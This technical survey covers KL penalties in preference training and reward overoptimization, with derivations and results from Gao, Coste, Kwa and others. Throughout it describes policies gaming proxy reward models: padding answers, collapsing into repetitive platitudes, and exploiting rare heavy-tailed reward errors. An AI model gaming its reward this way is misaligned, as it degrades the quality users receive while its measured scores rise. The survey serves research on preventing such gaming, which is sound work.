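# Adaptive KL Regularization in Preference Optimization and Its Effect on Reward Overoptimization

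## Preference training, the KL penalty and overoptimization

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people like its responses better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate examples of good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. The score only approximates what people want, and if training raises it far enough, the responses get worse. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. They measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another.

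Researchers have proposed many rules for varying the strength of this penalty. Such a rule might raise the best quality that training can reach, or it might only change where training ends along the same rise and fall in quality that would occur without it.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

In an early and clear case, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with a model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts (supervised fine-tuning). Hired labelers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. The researchers then built a reward model from a copy of the supervised model, adding a layer that outputs a single number for a post and a summary.

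That number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, with r for the reward model's score, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over all comparisons, where y₁ is the response the labeler chose and y₂ is the other. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so only differences between scores carry information.

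In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) when the outcome is better than a learned value model predicted, and lowers it when the outcome is worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also proposes clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so that moving the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 does not further improve the training objective.

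*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its recent version in one round of updates, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the starting point, so the KL penalty is used for that.

### The penalized objective and its solution

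Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the model from which training measures divergence. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model at the start of preference training. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is an average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β says how much reward a given amount of divergence must earn to be worth having. The divergence itself is

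KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)],

again averaged over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat means that the policy's responses are, in geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

In practice, the trainer samples a response and sums the difference in log-probability over its tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Lambert notes that standard GRPO code puts the penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward.

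Because of the direction of the divergence, the penalty is large when the policy favors responses that the reference almost never gives, but small when the policy only drops some of the reference's usual responses. A policy that drops responses holding half of the reference's probability mass, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

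This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out in full, is short. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into the minimization of

E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) − r(x, y)/β].

Now define a new distribution

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q gives KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is q. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on the subject, calls it the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale. A response that the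 reference can never produce keeps probability zero however high its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is short and lacks detail, B is accurate, and C is long and padded. The reward model gives longer responses higher scores, with 0 points for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
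| A, short and thin | 0.70 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
| B, accurate | 0.25 | 1 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| C, long and padded | 0.05 | 2 | 0.211 | 0.912 |

At β = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e² gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.749, gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25 the exponents are 0, 4 and 8, so the factor for C is almost 3,000 and its probability rises to about 91%.

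The divergence at β = 1 is 0.400 · log(0.400/0.70) + 0.389 · log(0.389/0.25) + 0.211 · log(0.211/0.05), or 0.25 nats. At β = 0.25 it is 2.54 nats, so cutting the coefficient to a quarter multiplies the divergence by about ten. It cannot grow much further, because a policy that always answers with C has a divergence of log 20, or 3.00 nats. Average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference to 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.91 at β = 0.25.

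These figures describe the optimum. A real run starts at the reference, with zero divergence, and moves toward q but may stop well short of it.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for q has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and q as the posterior. In this view, training with the penalty is variational inference, which means searching the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

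Korbak and colleagues support this reading by arguing that, without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They blame the objective, which gives no weight to the original model's variety. The collapse may not always be a fault, and they grant that for a translation or a summary there is a case for caring only about the best output. They reply that a full distribution also lets one measure the model's uncertainty.

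The Bayesian reading explains why the objective should include a penalty toward the reference. It offers limited guidance on choices such as the value of β, as the paper acknowledges. It also treats the reward as given, so any errors in the reward carry over to the posterior.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward is the experiment's stand-in for true quality, and it comes from human raters, a judge model, or often a larger reward model. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

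The example with three responses already shows overoptimization. Suppose that the padded response C is actually no better than A, so that the gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The average gold reward is then the probability of B. It is 0.25 under the reference, 0.39 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 0.25, even though the proxy reward went up at each step. The average gold reward is highest at a β of about 0.76, where it reaches 0.40 at a divergence of 0.47 nats.

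No other value of β does better, because changing β only moves the optimum along one curve. But a policy with the same divergence of 0.47 nats that raised only B's probability would score about 0.71. The shortfall comes from the reward model's mistake about C, which changing β does not correct. The reward-KL frontier is the highest gold reward reached at each divergence from the starting model, and one method fully improves on another only if it raises this frontier.

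Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on fresh examples of the same task. In overoptimization, as Lambert explains, the policy improves on the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

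A reward model that predicts human choices well at first can become unreliable later because its training data come from a limited range of responses, and reinforcement learning moves the policy out of that range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, since nothing in its data contradicts this. Gao et al. also report that very long answers were a real problem in their other experiments, in cases where a short answer would have been better.

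Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. They asked labelers to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of human evaluators. When the edit also shortened the summary, the figure fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for humans. An error of that size does little harm while summaries stay close to the lengths in the training data. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the policy drifts toward responses where the error is largest. With enough optimization, the scores of an earlier version of their reward model became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

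Random noise in the reward model would not by itself produce this result. Gao and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent noise, where the noise is either normal or tightly bounded. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy predicts, but it keeps rising. Since they observed the gold reward fall, there must be another cause. They expect that it is mainly failure outside the training distribution.

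### A reward model in place of the human

Studying overoptimization requires measuring true quality many times during training, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and held out a tenth of the pairs as a test set. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a policy against a proxy. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could track both rewards throughout a run. The gold reward rose and then fell as divergence grew.

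Real labelers can misjudge what they themselves want, and a gold model that stands in for them leaves out this gap between labels and intentions. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calls this omission its main limitation. It also warns that the results might not carry over to human labels because reward models may make similar errors. The proxy and gold models in its experiments all share the GPT-3 architecture, so a proxy may match the gold model's preferences more closely than it would a person's. The gold model's labels are also perfectly consistent, whereas labelers in the summarization project agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. The set-up is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to estimating how much optimization a real product can tolerate.

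### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution and turn it around. If π is the optimal policy for some reward r, then taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

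The sum Z(x) runs over all possible responses, and nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss for a pair in which the labeler chose y₁ over y₂:

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] ).

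The policy serves as its own reward model, with β · log(π/π₀) as the implicit reward. Training amounts to ordinary classification on stored preference pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the coefficient β multiplies a KL penalty that the trainer measures on fresh responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), β determines how much the policy's log-probabilities must change relative to the reference to match a given preference. Suppose people choose y₁ over y₂ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. To match that rate, the policy must raise the log-ratio of y₁ above that of y₂ by 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. A smaller β thus lets the policy move further from the reference, as in reinforcement learning. However, the DPO loss uses only the responses in the dataset and doesn't measure KL divergence on the responses the policy would now generate.

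The coefficient β also affects each update. The gradient raises the probability of y₁ and lowers that of y₂, with a weight of β · σ(r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### What can be adjusted

Lambert describes the KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, though several recent recipes for reasoning and tool-using models omit it. The most obvious thing to adjust is the coefficient β, which can stay constant, follow a schedule, or depend on the reward or the individual pair of responses. A feedback rule can also raise or lower β until the measured KL matches a fixed target, as in the first RLHF work on language models. The reference π₀ need not remain the initial model,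 and replacing it with the current policy resets the penalty to zero. When training stops also affects how far the policy moves from the reference, whatever the value of β, because the policy approaches its optimum over many updates.

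## What a constant KL coefficient does

The simplest rule is to keep β at one value for the whole run. The usual point of comparison is the work of Gao and colleagues, who fitted a curve to the rise and fall of gold reward and then repeated the training with several values of β. The repeated runs test whether the penalty changes the curve or only the point on it where a run settles.

### The shape of the curve

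In their main runs, Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies from the previous section, with β set to zero. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: for small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL. They therefore worked with its square root. With d = √KL, the formula for reinforcement learning is

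R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where R is the gold reward and a and b are constants fitted to each set of runs. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d. Setting it to zero gives the location of the peak, and substituting that back gives the height:

d* = exp(a/b − 1) and R* = b · d*.

The curve crosses zero again at d = exp(a/b), which is e times d*. A policy has therefore lost all its gains once its KL reaches e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak, and beyond that it is worse than the model it started from.

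If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, d* is exp(1.5), or about 4.48. The gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL is about 20 nats and returns to zero near 148 nats. The curve is fairly flat around the peak. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at a quarter of the peak's KL, about 5 nats, and 61% at four times the peak's KL, about 80 nats.

For reinforcement learning, the same value of the constant a fit proxy reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. Small changes in b matter a lot because b appears in an exponent. If a stronger proxy lowered b from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the peak would move from 20 to 41 nats and the best gold reward would rise from 1.79 to 2.24. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were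 barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Policy size had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better at the start, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

The formula is an empirical fit without a derivation. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small divergences. The researchers tried versions with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed a third constant. They chose the form after looking at the reinforcement learning data. They tested their formula for best-of-n sampling more rigorously. This method draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold reward follows R(d) = d(a − b·d). The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

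Best-of-n reaches a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even n = 60,000 amounts to only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL to get the same improvement, and its gold reward starts to fall at a higher KL. The KL at which gold reward peaks under one training method is therefore a poor guide to where it peaks under another. The pattern of gold reward rising and then falling is more general, and also appears in DPO.

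### How β selects a point

With β above zero, the penalized objective has an optimum at a finite divergence. Suppose, for example, that the proxy's scores on the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The optimum multiplies this distribution by exp(r/β) and rescales it, which raises the mean by 1/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference is then 1/(2β²) nats, so the gain in mean proxy reward is proportional to √KL. This is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at larger divergences.

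The following table joins this idealized proxy to the example curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| β | KL at the optimum (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.55 |
| 0.158 | 20 | 6.3 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10.0 | 1.54 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 20.0 | −0.84 |

A real reward model would not keep producing normally distributed scores 20 standard deviations out, so the last row only indicates a direction. Any β between 0.1 and 0.3 gives at least 85% of the best gold reward, so a rough choice can be good enough. Setting β too low is riskier than setting it too high. Doubling β from its best value loses less gold reward than halving it, and cutting it to a third of that value leaves the policy worse than the reference. The proxy reward can't be used to detect this decline, because it keeps rising as β falls.

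By construction, no value of β in this table does better than 1.79. The example assumes that gold reward depends on KL alone, and the sweep tested whether that holds in real training.

### The penalty sweep

Gao and colleagues varied β with the policy and the proxy both fixed at 1.2 billion parameters. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With a larger β, KL and the gold reward leveled off together. But when they plotted gold reward against KL, the runs fell on the same curve, so the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of β or training time.

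"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that the penalty acts like early stopping. A run with a suitable β ends with the same gold reward as an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL, and neither raises the reward-KL frontier. In practice, the penalized run settles by itself, while the unpenalized run needs a rule for when to stop.

At any given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. The exact solution from the previous section offers a possible reason. The penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, because a policy that scored better at the same KL would also score better on the penalized objective. A penalty therefore favors the changes that raise proxy reward most for a given KL, whether or not they also raise gold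 reward. A developer who sees only the proxy reward would think the penalized run is better than an unpenalized run at the same KL, even though its gold reward is not measurably higher.

Because of the wider gap, Gao and colleagues left β at zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. PPO's clipping still limited each update in those experiments, which indirectly slowed the growth of the total KL. They say they do not know why this indirect limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Because the sweep compares clipping alone with clipping plus a penalty, its results might differ with an algorithm that lacks clipping.

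They warn of some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly kept the default PPO settings, and the sweep covers one policy size and one proxy size. The equivalence with early stopping is therefore a careful observation in one set-up, with weaker support than the curve itself, whose shape they recovered across many proxies and saw again, by eye, in a second environment built on web-browsing answers. They also extended the formula to repeated rounds with new reward models, a case closer to resetting the reference.

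### Does a higher penalty help at equal KL?

In a chapter on overoptimization, Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. This claim about the frontier conflicts with the sweep, where runs with equal KL had equal gold reward and the penalized runs had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. Given the warning about hyperparameters, Lambert could still be right in other set-ups, but the book cites no experiment at that point, so the sweep is the better evidence.

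Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the gold-model set-up with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model 7 billion, and their main proxy 44 million. In some experiments, they also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They recovered the earlier trends for proxy size and amount of data, but they do not report whether runs with different β fall on the same curve.

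Their main interest was in a different remedy. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and combined the five scores in one of three ways:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

The lowest score and the variance-adjusted mean are conservative. A response that one reward model overrates does not get a high reward if another model scores it low, or if the five disagree strongly. The plain mean lacks this protection because one badly inflated score still raises it.

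With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a β of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this large penalty significantly reduced gold reward. With either conservative ensemble, a β of 0.01 eliminated overoptimization without notably reducing gold reward. With β at zero, the ensembles reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. When training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, a conservative ensemble with the small penalty remained stable.

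The β that prevents gold reward from declining can be much larger than the β that gives the highest final gold reward. Coste and colleagues found that β = 0.01 gave a single reward model its best final gold reward after 3,000 steps, the same value as for the conservative ensembles, even with noisy labels. The coefficient that prevented any decline was 20 times as large. A developer who raises β until the curve stops falling may go well past the value that gives the highest quality, because the curve also doesn't fall when the penalty keeps the run from getting near the peak.

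Results also varied across the five seeds. In the best-of-n experiments, the reward model with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, the right β depends on random variation in reward-model training that validation loss, the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, does not reveal.

The KL values in this work are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio. This avoids negative estimates but inflates large divergences. A response with a log-ratio of 10 nats counts as 50 in the average under this formula and as 10 under the ordinary one. The gold rewards and the values of β do not depend on the estimate.

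The ensembles change the reward that the policy maximizes, so they can reach gold rewards that no β reaches with a single proxy. The penalty only controls how strongly the policy optimizes the reward it is given. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximizes a faulty proxy, only within a smaller KL range. This limits the damage without repairing the reward. The ensemble results suggest that the penalty is still useful, since even the conservative rewards needed a small one under PPO.

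### Stability and variety

Other experiments support a constant penalty for reasons mostly unrelated to the frontier. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) replaced PPO with a supervised method. For each prompt, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model generates 16 responses, a reward model selects the best, and the LLaMA model is then trained to imitate it, with a KL penalty added to the loss. They tested coefficients from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds for each.

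With no KL penalty, the model reached the highest reward but collapsed into giving nearly the same answer to everything. Typical symptoms in some models were apologies attached to refusals, irrelevant platitudes at the end of each response, and invented messages about working in technical support. In a run with a coefficient of 0.35, the reward leveled off slightly lower, but the similarity between responses stayed close to that of the original model. Starting from a model already trained to follow instructions widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied responses.

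These results do not show how the coefficient affects gold reward. Mukobi and colleagues scored responses with a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, and found that its scores tended to agree with the proxy's. If the second model shares the proxy's mistakes, it cannot detect a policy that exploits them. They measured reward hacking by the overlap in wording between pairs of responses, which detects repetition but misses bad answers that vary in wording.

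Their penalty also reverses the usual direction of the divergence. It uses KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence of the reference from the policy, averaged over the reference's responses. The usual penalty stays small when a policy drops some of the reference's responses, but this one becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference could produce. The reversed penalty protects variety almost by definition, so the flat similarity curve may be due more to the direction of the divergence than to the value of the coefficient.

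Mukobi and colleagues also trained comparison models with PPO, using the usual penalty with β fixed at 0.2. Both PPO models did considerably worse when GPT-4 compared pairs of responses from eight models, and the researchers suspect overoptimization. In the work on ensembles, the same value eliminated overoptimization with a single reward model. The two projects differ in almost everything else, including reward scale and policy size. Because β weights the KL against the reward, a coefficient of 0.2 may not restrain the policy equally in both.

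Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked whether the reference model is needed. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and does not use the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization task, and GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries.

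With β at 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL-penalized runs stayed stable at all three model sizes. At the same learning rate, the runs with an entropy bonus quickly overoptimized at every bonus coefficient tested. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented this in the 1-billion-parameter model, but that model did equally well at the lower rate without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at a twentieth of the original rate and never beat its supervised starting point.

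Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how each term responds when the policy drifts from the reference. The KL penalty grows and pushes the policy back, whereas the entropy bonus is larger for responses that are less probable under the policy, so it rewards drift. Consistent with this, the KL between successive versions of the policy stayed bounded in the penalized runs and kept rising in the entropy runs. Narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not stop the rise in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it penalized entropy, prevented overoptimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the entropy term is only part of the problem.

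This is good evidence that the penalty stabilizes training. It doesn't show whether the penalty changes the frontier, because Çağatan and Akgün used only one value of β and compared it with a different kind of regularizer. A penalty could prevent collapse without changing the gold reward that Gao and colleagues found at each KL. Çağatan and Akgün also used one random seed per configuration, and they describe their account of the mechanism as correlational.

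The two sets of results differ on whether a policy's size affects how much KL it tolerates. Gao and colleagues found the peak at almost the same KL for a small and a large policy. In the entropy runs, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models tolerated amounts of KL at which the 2.8-billion-parameter model had severely overoptimized. Each size was run with a single seed, so the odd result for the middle size could be chance. If it is real, a KL limit tuned on one model may be unsafe for another.

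### Preference data and the KL budget

The curve of Gao and colleagues takes the reward model as given. They varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for how a and b depend on it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one for the height of the peak. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the policy may reach, the best achievable gold reward grows roughly as

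√min(log M, K).

Their theoretical model assigns each possible response an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over the reference then has two separate limits.

The limit from divergence holds for any proxy. A standard inequality relating averages to KL bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. The highest of N independent normal draws averages about σ√(2 log N), which leads to a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits, and Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of it, with or without noise in the labels.

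The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If we take p = 1 for simplicity, the two limits meet at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data thus justifies less than twice the divergence, and raises the ceiling on gold reward by about 37%. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the KL at the optimum was proportional to 1/β², so a constant coefficient tuned on the smaller dataset would be somewhat too strict for the larger one and should fall by about 27%.

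The theory explains why gold reward stops rising better than it explains why gold reward then falls. In its construction, the proxy reward for each response is the best estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Average gold reward therefore equals average proxy reward, and increasing the KL budget beyond the data limit neither raises nor lowers gold reward. Gold reward can decline, as it does in experiments, only if the proxy is worse than the best estimate its data allow.

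Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The tests could not distinguish √log M from log M for that proxy, but they favored √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The slow, logarithmic growth is therefore better established than the square root.

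They obtained similar fits when they replaced best-of-n with the exact solution of the penalized objective, computed by reweighting 8,192 responses from the reference for each prompt. This brings the rule closer to training with a constant β, but they did not train a policy. Reweighting 8,192 samples also cannot produce a divergence above log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so these experiments indicate how a KL budget should grow with the data, but not how many nats a PPO run should use.

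## What KL divergence can and cannot bound

Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in the proxy reward. Whether a small divergence guarantees a small error depends mainly on how badly the proxy can overrate rare responses.

Let e be the error on a response, defined as its proxy reward minus its gold reward, and let m be the average error over the reference model's responses. Adding the same error to every response doesn't change how responses compare, so the relevant quantity is how far training raises the average error above m. The gain in gold reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus this rise.

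### Errors with thin tails

The exact solution of the penalized objective came from multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). If we multiply them by exp(t·e) instead, for some positive t, the policy's KL divergence from the resulting distribution still cannot be negative. Written out, this fact becomes the Donsker-Varadhan inequality,

E[e] ≤ (1/t) · ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀[exp(t·e)] ),

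where E averages over the policy's responses and E₀ over the reference model's.

An error is sub-Gaussian if log E₀[exp(t(e − m))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, so that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. A normally distributed error satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation, and an error confined to an interval satisfies it with σ equal to half the interval's width. The rise in average error is then at most KL/t + tσ²/2, the same expression that limited the gold reward in the work of Aouad and colleagues. Minimizing it over t again gives

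E[e] − m ≤ σ√(2 KL).

With σ = 1, the average error can rise by at most 4 at a divergence of 8 nats, and by at most 2 at 2 nats.

A policy can satisfy this bound and still overoptimize. In the earlier example with three responses, the proxy overrates the padded response C by 2 and makes no error on the others, so the bound holds with σ = 1. At β = 0.25 the divergence is 2.54 nats, and the bound allows the mean error to rise by 2.25. It actually rises by 1.72, which is more than the proxy reward gained, so the gold reward falls from 0.25 to 0.08. The bound guarantees an improvement in gold reward only if the proxy gain exceeds σ√(2 KL). When proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the penalized optimum gains s√(2 KL), so the guarantee requires the error to vary less than the proxy score.

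### Heavy-tailed errors

The sub-Gaussian bound breaks down when a few rare responses have enormous errors. Suppose the reference produces one particular response with a probability of one in a million, the proxy overrates it by 1,000, and all other responses have zero error. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to that response has a divergence of

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats,

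and its average error rises by 10. The standard deviation of the error under the reference is only 1. For a sub-Gaussian error with σ = 1, the same divergence would allow a rise of just 0.41. Testing the reward model on the reference's own outputs would probably not reveal the problem, because a sample of 1,000 responses has a 0.1% chance of including the bad one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence from the reference policy does not bound expected proxy reward if that reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Some policy then has an expected proxy reward above any chosen target while its divergence stays below any chosen positive limit.

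The proof uses a policy that gives responses scoring above a threshold t a total probability of c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference's probability of exceeding t. If P = exp(−t), the logarithm grows as fast as t, and adding 10 to the average reward takes close to 10 nats however large t is. If P = 1/t³, the logarithm grows much more slowly, and the same increase takes 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.002 nats at t = 100,000.

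When the heavy tail comes from the errors and the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies have a huge proxy reward and almost the same gold reward as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the gold reward at the penalized optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under independence, the weight exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the gold reward and another for the error, so favoring high errors does not lower the gold reward.

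The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist near the reference, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing under a fixed β. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a finite value, as a target-KL controller does. To raise the proxy reward at constant KL, a policy can make its rare exploits more extreme, but it must reduce either their frequency or the quality of its ordinary responses. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, the policy loses less of that reward by lowering quality than by making exploits rarer. This is an informal argument about a toy model, and nobody has shown it in a language model.

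Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

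They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to it would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats but the average reward by less than 0.03, far too small a gain for this exploit to matter. The evidence therefore favors light tails, at least in these two models. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the distribution of errors only indirectly, through the distribution of rewards.

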